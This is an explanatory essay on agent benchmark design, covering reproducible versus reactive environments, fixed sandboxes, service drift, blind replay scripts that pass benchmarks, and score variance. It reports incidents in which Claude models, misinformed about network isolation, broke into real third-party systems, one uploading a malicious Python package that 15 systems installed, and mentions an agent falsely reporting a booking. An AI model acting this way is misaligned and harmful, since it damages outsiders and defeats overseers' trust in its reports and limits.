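# Reproducibility and reactivity in the design of agent benchmark environments

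## The parts of an agent benchmark, and what reproducible and reactive mean

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal in several steps, acting on things outside itself and using the results to choose its next action. The lecture slides *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013) define an agent as a system "situated in some environment" that can act there on its own to meet objectives delegated to it. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries them out and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

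An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks with a procedure for scoring agents on them. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and customers use the scores to judge what an agent could do for them. Most benchmarks start every attempt from the same saved state, change nothing unless the agent acts, and apply a fixed check at the end. This makes scores easy to produce and easy for others to repeat. In real work, however, people respond to what the agent does, things happen while it is busy, and its earlier mistakes persist. A designer can build all of this into a benchmark, but this makes the results harder to repeat, and how much harder depends on what exactly one wants to repeat.

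### From the starting state to the score

Take a hotel-booking task. The instruction asks for a double room for the nights of 12 and 13 March, within a kilometre of a conference centre, with free cancellation, at no more than €150 a night. The booking site lists three hotels:

| Hotel | Price per night | Distance | Free cancellation | Double rooms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | €140 | 0.8 km | yes | 1 |
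| Birch | €120 | 0.6 km | no | 4 |
| Cedar | €165 | 0.4 km | yes | 3 |

This table and an empty list of reservations form the starting state. The agent's possible actions are to search, open a hotel's page, message the hotel, book, cancel and stop. Rules determine what each action does. For example, booking a room at Alder lowers its stock by one and adds a line to the list of reservations. A responder answers messages in place of a real person or organisation. Here it is a script that sends the same polite acknowledgement in reply to every message. Together, the things the agent acts on or hears from make up the environment.

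When the agent stops, a grader scores the run. The grader checks the list of reservations and gives a pass if there is exactly one, at Alder, for the right nights. It ignores the agent's account of what happened. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may report a successful booking when the database holds no reservation. A run is one attempt, from starting state to score (Anthropic calls it a "trial").

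Two of the best-known benchmarks have these parts. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a snapshot of a real Python codebase and the text of a reported issue, then grades the agent's code change by running the project's tests. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 codebases. In each task, at least one test has to go from failing to passing, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing features still work. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent mouse and keyboard control of a virtual desktop computer in a prepared state, and a script written for each of its 369 tasks checks the result.

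Both benchmarks were very hard when they appeared. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the SWE-bench issues, and the best model on OSWorld completed 12.24% of the tasks. According to Anthropic, models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a later version of SWE-bench, by early 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor from XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. With scores this high, readers need to know what kind of environment the models were tested in.

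### One step as a function

A run is a chain of steps, and a single formula covers each of them:

**next state = f(state, action, outside event, random draw)**

The state is everything in the environment at that moment, including anything a responder remembers. An outside event is a change during the run that the agent did not cause, such as another customer taking the last room. The random draw is a number that determines whatever the rules leave to chance. The function f represents the rules, including how the responder answers.

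Xie and colleagues model each step in OSWorld as a function of only the current state and the agent's action. This describes a fixed environment, where every run starts in the same state and only the agent's actions change it, by deterministic rules. The function is a slight idealisation because some OSWorld tasks concern live facts, such as someone's citation count. For these tasks, the grading script fetches the current value from the internet.

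Ng and Jordan (2013) observe in *PEGASUS* that one can rewrite any environment containing chance as a deterministic one that receives its random numbers from outside. Suppose a hotel clerk grants a discount one time in three. The designer can draw a number evenly between 0 and 1 and have the clerk grant the discount if the number is at most 1/3. If the designer draws all the numbers before the run and keeps the list, the clerk's behaviour still looks random to the agent, but anyone with the list can replay it exactly. Ng and Jordan use the same lists for every strategy they compare, so that all of them meet the same luck. Designers rarely store the list itself and instead keep a seed, which is a single number from which a program regenerates the random draws.

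### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Some people call a benchmark reproducible when others can set up *the same task instance*, meaning the same starting state, rules and grader. A saved copy of the hotel database and its software is enough for this, but what happens after the agent's first action may still differ between runs.

A stricter requirement is *the same response to the same actions*. If an engineer records all of an agent's actions and replays them, the environment should pass through the same states. Outside events and random draws must therefore repeat as well. Engineers need this property to find out why a run failed.

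Readers of a published score usually want *the same distribution of scores over repeated runs*. Another laboratory that tests the same agent many times should get the same average, within statistical error. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, a benchmark built on simulations of electricity grids, call their work reproducible "in a metric-based sense". They fix the cases and the evaluator, and measure how the agent's behaviour varies over repeated runs. In one task, repairing a faulty model of a solar plant, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all ten sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in nine of ten. Ten sessions are too few to show which is more reliable, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass all ten about 35% of the time.

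The Haiku result also shows that a fixed environment does not produce identical runs, because the agent itself varies. Engineers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* that some variation remains even then, because parallel processors can round the same sums differently. Small differences then compound over a long run. This is in tension with their goal of "hermetic determinism", under which runs at different times should follow equivalent paths, because sealing the environment does not remove the model's variation.

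A benchmark can be reproducible in one of the last two senses but not the other. Suppose a language model without a seed plays the clerk at Cedar and offers a discount in 60% of runs, and the agent completes the task in 90% of the runs with an offer and 50% of those without. The agent's expected score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. A second laboratory using the same clerk would still measure about 74%, even if no two conversations matched. If the company behind the clerk's model then replaces it with one that offers the discount in only 30% of runs, the same agent's expected score falls 12 points, to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%.

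### Four meanings of "reactive"

In the weakest sense, an environment is reactive if *the world changes when the agent acts*. The fixed hotel task already has this property, because a booking uses up a room. Such environments are usually called "interactive". *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) counts OSWorld among "online interactive environments", in contrast to datasets of recorded sessions, where the agent's actions can't change what happens next.

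An environment can be both interactive and static. Wooldridge and colleagues call an environment static if only the agent's actions can change it, and *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark with sudden changes of circumstance, uses the word in the same way. SWE-bench is both interactive and static, because an agent working on an issue edits files and runs code, and nothing else changes the environment. (In the original 2023 set-up, the model only wrote one patch.) Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) accordingly list it among static set-ups in *Gaia2*. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) uses "static" differently, to mean that an environment's tools and data formats stay the same throughout the evaluation. Such an environment could still produce many unexpected events during a run.

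"Reactive" is most useful as a name for three further properties that make an environment more than interactive. The lecture slides use the word instead for an agent that responds to changes in time. Each of the three properties changes the hotel task in a different way.

*Other parties adapt.* If a clerk who reads the messages replaces the script at Cedar, what the agent can buy depends on what it writes. The clerk lowers the price to €150 if the agent mentions Alder's price, but keeps it at €165 if the agent reveals that it has no alternative.

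*Events occur without the agent.* At 10:20 another customer takes Alder's last double room. The simulated clock advances by set rules, not in real time. An agent that checked for rooms at 10:15 and tries to book at 10:25 is relying on outdated information. *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, uses nearly the same example, a hotel that fills up, to show how quickly an agent's knowledge can go out of date.

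*State carries over into later tasks.* Suppose the traveller has €575 for two trips, and the second trip also needs two nights, with the cheapest suitable room at €140 a night. An agent that books Alder for the first trip spends €280 and has €295 left, which is enough for the second. An agent that bargains Cedar down to €150 a night also does what the first instruction asked, but it spends €300 and has €275 left, which is €5 too little.

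SWE-bench has none of these three properties. No maintainer objects to the agent's approach, no colleague changes the code while the agent works, and a clumsy fix to one issue doesn't make the next one harder. A benchmark can have some of the properties without the others. tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, has a language model play the customer. In *OSWorld 2.0*, new emails and chat messages can arrive during a task, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions from a limited set of facts, but each task starts from its own prepared workspace.

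Few of the most cited benchmarks have environments that change by themselves. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 522 prominent benchmarks from their papers, and found claims of conditions that change during the task in only 45 (9%). This method may miss features that exist in the software but aren't described in the paper. The share was 34% among 523 conference papers picked because they looked organisational or game-like, so such environments exist but seldom become standard. Barres and colleagues think this is partly because agents are harder to measure reliably and fairly when other actors can alter the world.

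### Why an opponent can adapt and still repeat itself

Reproducibility and reactivity are logically compatible. A chess program, for example, has both properties if its seed is fixed and it searches to a set depth on a single processor thread. (With a time limit instead, it would search less on a busy computer and might choose another move.) It adapts to every move its opponent makes, so it may well answer a king's pawn opening differently from a queen's pawn opening. If the opponent plays the same moves again, the game will be exactly the same.

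The program's reply is a function of the board and the seed. The next state is the result of applying the agent's move to the board and then applying the program's reply. Since one function followed by another is still a function, the whole step is as deterministic as in a fixed environment. *Environment types*, a lecture slide from the National University of Singapore, classes chess without a clock as both static and multi-agent, and the two labels are compatible.

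The same reasoning applies to the other reactions. An outside event can repeat exactly, as when a room always sells at 10:20 on a simulated clock. With carried state, each task starts from the final state of the previous one, and replaying all the actions reproduces the whole series. But from the second task onward, two agents that behaved differently no longer face the same task instance, even if every rule in the environment is deterministic.

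The conflict between the two aims is therefore practical, and it begins with the responder. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a convincing hotel clerk can't be specified so briefly, so a designer who wants one usually has to use a language model or hire a person. Barres and colleagues regard it as an open question whether simulated people are valid substitutes for real ones. The random draws also become hard to control. Ng and Jordan remark that their rewriting does not readily apply to a physical apparatus, because nobody can supply its random numbers. The same is true of a human clerk, and of a language model running on another company's servers if the company offers no dependable way to fix the seed.

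If a clerk can give three materially different replies to each of five messages, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible conversations, and a small change in the agent's wording can determine which one occurs. Two agents that start from identical databases may never be in the same situation again. Zhu and colleagues want environments to be static and deterministic because otherwise an evaluator cannot tell whether a failure was due to the agent or to harder circumstances. They accept that such environments are less realistic, and would use them alongside real deployment.

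Diverging runs are also harder to grade. In the fixed hotel task, the grader only has to check for a reservation at Alder. Once the clerk at Cedar can bargain, a reservation there at €150 is also correct. After 10:20 Alder is no longer available, and if the clerk at Cedar has also refused to go below €165, no hotel qualifies. The agent should then make no reservation and send the traveller a message explaining why. When the budget carries over, the grader has to decide whether to penalize the agent for a booking at Cedar that met every requirement of the first instruction but made the second trip unaffordable.

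## Building a fixed sandbox, what it buys, and how it can be passed from memory

Most designers avoid these grading problems by building a sandbox, a fixed, isolated copy of the software and data that a task needs. Suppose a designer starts from a real booking website and wants the hotel task to work exactly the same way in three years. On the live site, at least five kinds of change could alter an agent's score by then, and each has its own remedy.

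| Source of drift | Effect on the hotel task | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | The booking button moves to another page | Container or snapshot |
| Traces of earlier runs | A previous run has already taken Alder's last room | Reset to a saved state |
| Passing time | 12 March is in the past, and the site refuses the booking | Frozen clock and data |
| Outside services | The map service now puts Alder 1.1 km from the centre | Recorded or imitated responses |
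| Changing judges | A new model rejects a booking that its predecessor accepted | Program that checks the final state |

### Building the copy

A container packages an application with the other programs it depends on, so that it runs the same way on another computer. A snapshot of a virtual machine saves a whole simulated computer, including its operating system and files. Either one keeps the software version fixed. *SKILL.nb* (2026) examines what happens when the version changes, using GitLab, a website where programmers manage shared code. It draws on a pool of 180 tasks written for GitLab 15.7 and compares that version with 16.11 and 18.9. The tasks stay much the same, but an agent's stored instructions for finding a button or filling in a form can stop working. However, a benchmark that stays with version 15.7 tests agents on software three major versions old.

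Before every run, a program restores the saved state. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduced DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 purpose-built mobile applications. Its software copies a prepared database into a simulated phone, along with a file that sets the opening screen. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues point out that WorkArena, a benchmark on the office platform ServiceNow, lacks an exact reset because its tasks run on remotely hosted copies of the platform.

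The clock needs separate treatment because a restored computer may still use today's date. With a simulated clock, every run begins at the same moment, and the conference in March is always in the future. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training agents to defend computer networks, derives its log times and all its random draws from the seed and never reads the real clock. Its automatic tests compute a fingerprint of everything an agent can observe during a run. If a developer accidentally made the simulator use the real time, the fingerprint would change and the test would fail.

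To handle outside services, the designer can perform the task once with the real map service and store every request with its response. During a test, a stand-in server looks up the agent's request and returns the stored response. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) cites StableToolBench (2024) as an earlier benchmark that used a virtual server to return stored responses. A 2025 successor, StableToolBench-MirrorAPI, imitated more than 7,000 real services.

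Any such server needs a rule for requests that are not in the recording. Suppose the recording contains the distance from Alder to the conference centre, and the agent requests the walking time. The server that Kamiński and colleagues use returns an error, so an agent that tries a new approach fails even if it would have worked in reality. They accept this so that all models face the same conditions, and they describe their scores as lower bounds. TravelBench, which they also mention, returns the most similar stored response instead. This keeps the run going, but the agent might receive the price for the wrong night. A program that imitates the service can answer any request, but it may return false information.

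The recording must also cover every channel to the outside. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for storing and replaying agent runs, substituted stored responses for language model calls but not for tool calls. None of its ten replays contacted a live model, but only two ran to completion. In a separate check, a replayed program received the stored model response but still tried to open a real network connection to the recorded machine. A designer can find such gaps by cutting off the network and checking what fails.

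Finally, a program checks the end state. DigiWorld's software compares the application's database before and after the run. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs seven existing agent benchmarks under common conditions, executes a reference solution from the same starting state and compares the agent's final state with the result. Using a language model as the judge would reintroduce a source of drift, because its maker can replace it. Its verdicts may also be unreliable even if the model stays the same. *WebForge* (2026) cites a BrowserArena finding that GPT-4o agreed with humans on only 68% of agent runs. A program always gives the same verdict on the same state, though that verdict can be wrong.

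### How much live services drift

Kamiński and colleagues measured the drift that recording removes. Their benchmark uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents call external tools. They let an agent solve tasks on 121 live servers and saved its successful runs. Later they replayed 246 of these runs against the live servers, with no model choosing the actions. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% reproduced the recorded effect exactly. Nearly all the rest succeeded but returned something different. The researchers could attribute breakage to a changed format or missing data in only 0.4% of completed calls, but another 320 calls failed for reasons they couldn't determine.

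The drift also varied greatly by subject. Tools for software developers reproduced 90% of the recorded effects, while search services for scholarly and government sources reproduced 19–25%. A live benchmark would therefore become unreliable faster in some subjects than others, and a model's score would depend on which subjects its tasks covered.

A changed response doesn't always spoil a task. If Birch raises its price from €120 to €125, Alder is still the right hotel. WebForge reports that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on 137 websites, expired within a year. The two figures come from different tasks and services, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many responses change without making the task impossible. The changes that do make a task impossible are still a problem for anyone comparing scores from different months.

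### What designers gain

A fixed sandbox makes comparisons fairer because every agent faces the same tasks. When live tasks stop working, evaluators must repair or drop them, and they make different choices. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how this happened with WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites that its creators had stopped maintaining. The developers of the agent Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. The developers of Skyvern, another agent, rewrote many tasks in ways that made them easier. An agent that passes 500 of the 643 tasks scores 78%. If the 55 excluded tasks were all among its failures, dropping them would raise its score to 85% (500 of 588).

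Maintainers can limit the damage with regular work. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark on the live web, commits its maintainers to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at intervals and to archiving every earlier version. But archiving a task doesn't preserve the website. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that websites' defences against automated visitors, such as CAPTCHAs, also interfere with tests and will probably become stricter.

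Zhu, Li and colleagues tested how much the choice between live and saved pages matters. For two sets of research tasks, they collected the official reference pages, checked them by hand, and ran the same models in the same harness on the live web and on the saved pages.

| Task set | Model | Score, live web | Score, saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
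| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four scores rose, but by very different amounts. On the first task set, the gap between the two models shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5, and on the second it grew from 4.3 points to 35. So the environment changes both how high models score and how far apart they appear to be.

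These differences reflect more than drift, as Zhu, Li and colleagues warn. On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared and some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors. But the saved collection also consisted of the pages that held the evidence, with less advertising and other clutter. Qwen took 4.3 steps on average in both conditions, while the text it had to process fell from about 127,000 tokens (word fragments) on the live web to 17,000 offline. The offline version is more repeatable, but it is probably also an easier search task. A designer who replaces the web with a small collection of saved pages should describe the score as a measure of reading and reasoning, with only a modest amount of searching.

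A failure in a fixed sandbox is more likely to be the agent's own. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web, 5 of 23 failures came from broken tasks. One agent looking for a restaurant met an error at one search engine and a CAPTCHA at the next. In the other four benchmarks, whose designers had more control over the software, broken tasks caused only 2 of 127 failures. The contrast is large, although the AssistantBench sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%, rather than the observed 22%.

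However, a sandbox doesn't guarantee that a task is possible. One OSWorld task required the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data, so every agent would have failed in the same way on every run.

Repeatable rules also help engineers find where a run went wrong. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites on which every click passes through a deterministic model of the site. All agents move through the same set of states, so an engineer can compare a successful and a failed run of the same task and look for the last state they shared. For most of the agents tested, the first wrong step after that point was usually to open the wrong item's page. Three small models had similar success rates, between 34% and 37%, but two of them differed in where they failed. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl (49.2%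 against 43.3%) but completed the task less often after finding it (73.9% against 78.6%). On a changing website, an engineer might not know whether the two agents had seen the same items.

A sandbox can be copied, so many agents can be tested or trained at once. If twenty agents share one booking site, the first takes Alder's last room and the other nineteen face a different task. If each agent has its own copy of the sandbox, each can book that room. Zhu, Li and colleagues gave every task its own copy and completed more than 400,000 runs. D'Oro and colleagues calculate that 20 runs of each of DigiWorld's 387 scenarios, or 7,740 runs per model, take a few hours if many containers run in parallel.

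Developers can use the same copies for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error over many runs. NetForge RL is built for this purpose, and its tests check that two environments running side by side don't affect each other. But a model trained in the environment later used to test it may learn the particular tasks instead of the general skill.

A fixed sandbox protects outsiders from harm. An agent that practises on a real booking site, for example, takes rooms from real guests. Kamiński and colleagues therefore require a sandbox for any server on which an agent can change data, a rule that affects 12% of their tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured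 and left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

### The general case for determinism

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that agents need predictable environments in practice as well as in tests. They focus mainly on commercial services, which they say should give consistent results for repeated requests, rank search results by relevance without random shuffling, return results that an independent source can confirm, and respond within a stated time. Both work at Alibaba, which runs large trading platforms and so could provide such services itself.

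Their central calculation assumes that the environment responds correctly at each step with probability δ and that errors are independent. An agent that never retries then completes a chain of k steps with probability at most δ^k. A six-step purchase therefore succeeds at most 53% of the time when δ is 0.9, and at most 26% when δ is 0.8.

The same calculation is a good reason to remove accidental faults from a benchmark. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of hitting a fault in the environment that ends the run. On a 50-step task, even a perfect agent would score only 0.99^50 = 60.5%. Two agents that would score 80% and 60% without faults would score about 48% and 36%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12, so a tester needs more runs to detect it.

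The argument is weaker where agents can notice a fault and try again. One independent retry per step raises the success rate of each step from 90% to 99%, and of the six-step purchase from 53% to 94%. Retries do use up a limited budget, as Ding and Wang reply, but an agent that recovers well is more useful than one that doesn't. A designer may therefore want some faults in the environment, provided they are deliberate and every agent faces the same ones.

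Ding and Wang also distinguish consistency from correctness. A service that always returns the same wrong price is perfectly consistent but has a δ of zero, while a service with some randomness can have a high δ if its answers are correct. Their calculation requires correctness at each step, and determinism is only one way to get it. Freezing a benchmark environment also preserves its mistakes, as OSWorld's battery task shows.

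### What benchmark papers disclose

Other laboratories can benefit from a sandbox only if they can find out exactly which one the designers used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't decide which score to cite.

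They then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public code. Eight of the papers covered agent benchmarks and four covered older tests with static questions. Each paper was scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five items: the benchmark version, the harness and environment, the model settings, the cost of the runs, and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20.

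None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and none identified its container by a digest. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the container's contents, so it changes whenever they do. Some papers instead gave a tag, a name such as "latest" that the maintainers can later attach to different contents. Someone who follows OSWorld's instructions a year after publication may therefore download a different environment without noticing. Publishing the digest too would take one extra line.

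The audit is small, and one person scored the papers in a single pass. For two papers, including OSWorld's, the auditor worked from the abstract and the code because no readable full text was available. Leaving out the item on harness and environment, which doesn't apply to static tests, lowers the agent papers' average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this item pulls the average down. A low score means that others would have trouble repeating the original experiments, not that the experiments were careless.

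Running someone else's sandbox can be difficult even when it is public. D'Oro and colleagues used only 96 of the 201 tasks in MobileWorld, a benchmark for phone agents. Of the rest, 40 needed outside services for which the team had no credentials, 57 relied on containers that were unstable on the team's machines, and 8 were shopping tasks that failed in every run of every model.

### Passing without looking at the screen

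A fixed environment responds the same way to the same actions, which makes its tasks repeatable but also makes it possible to pass them without seeing the screen. D'Oro and colleagues demonstrated this with a script of about one megabyte. For each task, they recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful run, and the script replayed them in order without receiving any images of the screen. They recorded Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld.

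| Benchmark | Source model | Blind script | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% | Always the same |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% | Always the same |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% | Varies |

The half-point difference on OSWorld is too small to mean anything, and the difference on MobileWorld is about eight tasks. A program that cannot read a screen could match a leading model, which matters more than either difference.

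The script's expected score can be calculated from the source agent's success rate and the number of attempts. Suppose the agent completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the experimenter runs it k times independently, keeping the actions of one successful run if there is one. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the experimenter obtains a recording with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

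If there is a recording, the replay always succeeds. The first action meets the same starting state as before and so leads to the same second state. The second action therefore leads to the same third state, and so on until the final state, which the grader has already passed once. Without a recording, the script fails. Its expected score on the task is therefore

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

This is also the formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The two are equal on every task, so their averages over the benchmark are equal too.

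If an agent succeeds on half its attempts (p = 0.5) and gets three attempts (k = 3), the chance that all three fail is 0.5³ = 0.125, so the script's expected score is 0.875. The script outscores the agent even though the agent's abilities haven't improved. On a harder task with p = 0.1, the script's expected score is 0.271 after three attempts and more than 0.95 after 29. With enough attempts, the script approaches a perfect score on every task that the agent can complete at all. Repeating the test doesn't expose the script, because it gets the same result on a given task every time.

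D'Oro and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks largely measure whether the agent knows the right sequence of actions, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Claude Opus 4.6 first had to find the sequence on OSWorld, with the screen in view. Its 70.6% score reflects real ability unless it had seen the tasks in training. A reader can't tell from the score whether a model worked out the solution or had seen it before. Prior exposure is quite possible, because the tasks stay the same for years and people publish detailed records of runs. Dong and colleagues took all the runs for their audit from public collections that include the individual actions.

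Reusing old actions can be legitimate. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a memory that lets an agent repeat a stored sequence to save effort, but checks each action against the current screen. If a button has moved, it looks for the new position, and it can reject the replay if the screen no longer matches. This is sensible for an assistant that books the same kind of room every month. In an environment that always starts in the same state, though, the checks would rarely find a difference, so the agent would score no higher than a script that replays the actions without checking.

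The proof also shows why pass@k can mislead when an agent operates software. The measure comes from code generation, where a tester can run several candidate programs separately and keep one that works. But an agent that books the wrong hotel on its first attempt has already spent the traveller's money, even if a later attempt succeeds.

### Varying the starting state

The remedy is to change the task slightly for each run. In the hotel task, a seed could determine the order of the hotels, their prices and the agent's starting page. With one seed, Alder is the right choice and is listed first. With another, Alder is full and the right choice is Cedar, now €145 and listed third, so replaying recorded clicks on the first hotel fails.

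If there are m equally likely variants, each needing different actions, and the script has recordings from only one, its expected score falls to (1 − (1 − p)^k)/m. With p = 0.5, k = 3 and m = 10, that is 8.75%, while an agent that reads the screen and does equally well on every variant still scores 50%.

A determined developer could defeat ten variants by recording them all and having the script identify the variant from its first screen. DigiWorld has more than 3.2 million configurations, because each application has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten opening screens, and the instructions vary in details such as the amount of a payment. The benchmark stays reproducible because anyone who uses the same configurations gets the same tasks. A designer can also keep some seeds secret until the test and publish them afterwards.

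Random variation can easily create tasks that are impossible or already complete. A seed might fill every suitable hotel, or start the run with the correct reservation already in the database. DigiWorld therefore runs three automatic checks before testing any agent. One confirms that a task's details match the data, so that a message in a smart-home task refers to a room that exists. Another checks preconditions, such as whether the account holds enough money for a transfer. The third runs the grader on the starting state and discards any variant that already passes.

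These checks catch many impossible tasks, but some that pass still can't be completed, for example when the account holds enough money but the transfer button is broken. Chung and colleagues can offer a stronger guarantee. Their generator creates exactly one item that meets all the requirements in the instruction. It also has access to every rule of the website, so it can derive a complete solution, and the designers test each site by replaying such solutions. This blind replay is useful for showing that a task is solvable, even though it is a poor way to earn a score.

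Varied starting states are one of five principles that D'Oro and colleagues propose for environments in which agents operate software. They abbreviate them as PRISM:

- **Privileged verification:** the grader reads the application's internal data wherever possible, and doesn't rely on screenshots.
- **Realistic environments:** the applications look and work like real ones.
- **Integrity-checked configurations:** automatic checks confirm that every variant is possible, coherent and not already complete.
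- **Sandboxed execution:** the environment needs nothing from outside and can return exactly to any chosen starting state.
- **Multifactorial variability:** several features, such as data and appearance, vary independently.

By its developers' own assessment, DigiWorld meets all five requirements, and none of ten existing benchmarks does. OSWorld fully meets the requirements for verification, realism and sandboxing, but it has only partial integrity checks and doesn't vary its tasks. Some of the ratings are open to question. For example, MobileWorld gets the top rating for isolation, although D'Oro and colleagues had to leave out 40 of its tasks because those tasks depend on outside services.

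DigiWorld's results suggest that the variation works as intended. The blind script still completed a few simple tasks, such as logging out or opening the list of contacts, where the button is in the same place in every variant. It failed almost completely when it had to search or filter data. Variation therefore has to change the actions a task requires, because new colours alone wouldn't stop a script that clicks at fixed positions.

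However, they can matter to an agent that does look. When only the visual theme differed, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate changed by an average of 16 percentage points across the 15 applications. Part of this is ordinary variation between runs, because the average ignores the direction of each change, so chance differences can't cancel out. Software updates could also add variation, as in the GitLab comparison. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) cites four other benchmarks that alter or disturb web environments and concludes that such changes can substantially affect agents' performance.

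DigiWorld varies the environment only before a run begins. Once the agent starts, the environment is as fixed as OSWorld's. A seed can fill Alder before the agent arrives, but it doesn't make the last room sell out between the agent's search and its booking. The clerk at Cedar answers every message with the same acknowledgement, and the next traveller starts with a full budget whatever the agent spent on this one. An agent could therefore pass every variant by reading each hotel's page once, writing down every remaining click, and carrying out the plan without looking at the screen again.

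## Deciding how many runs to make and what they cost

A language model's score can vary from run to run, even on a static benchmark such as SWE-bench, whereas a recorded script that replays its clicks in a fixed environment gets the same score every time. Most researchers run each task only once, so a published score is just one from the range that the same agent could have received. A designer has to work out how many runs would narrow that range enough to be useful, and whether the budget covers them.

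### How far scores spread

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this range on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of evaluations, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

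A simple formula shows where this spread comes from. If the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and luck on one task doesn't affect another, the variance of a full evaluation's score over N tasks is

**s² = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N**

Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves add nothing to the variance in its score between runs, and tasks that it solves half the time add the most. One of the combinations averaged 34.4%. If every task had been equally hard for it, the standard deviation would have been √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 percentage points. The measured value was 1.5 because the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Its pass^5, the chance of solving a task on all five attempts, was 15.5%, whereas equal difficulty would give 0.5%.

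### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation

Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points in three of the six combinations, and it was never smaller than at the model's recommended temperature.

The rounding differences mentioned earlier arise because a computer can get different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose it keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A model's output depends on billions of such sums, and the order of addition can change with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is processing. The differences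 are tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is more probable.

Once two runs differ by one token, the model continues from different text in each. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of the two harnesses, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first few percent of a run. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. The run that went on to search a single file put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the run that searched a whole directory succeeded.

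Temperature 0 can also change what a benchmark measures. In that harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. A designer who sets the temperature to 0 to make runs repeatable may be testing a worse agent than anyone would use, without getting a steadier score.

### Hardware limits

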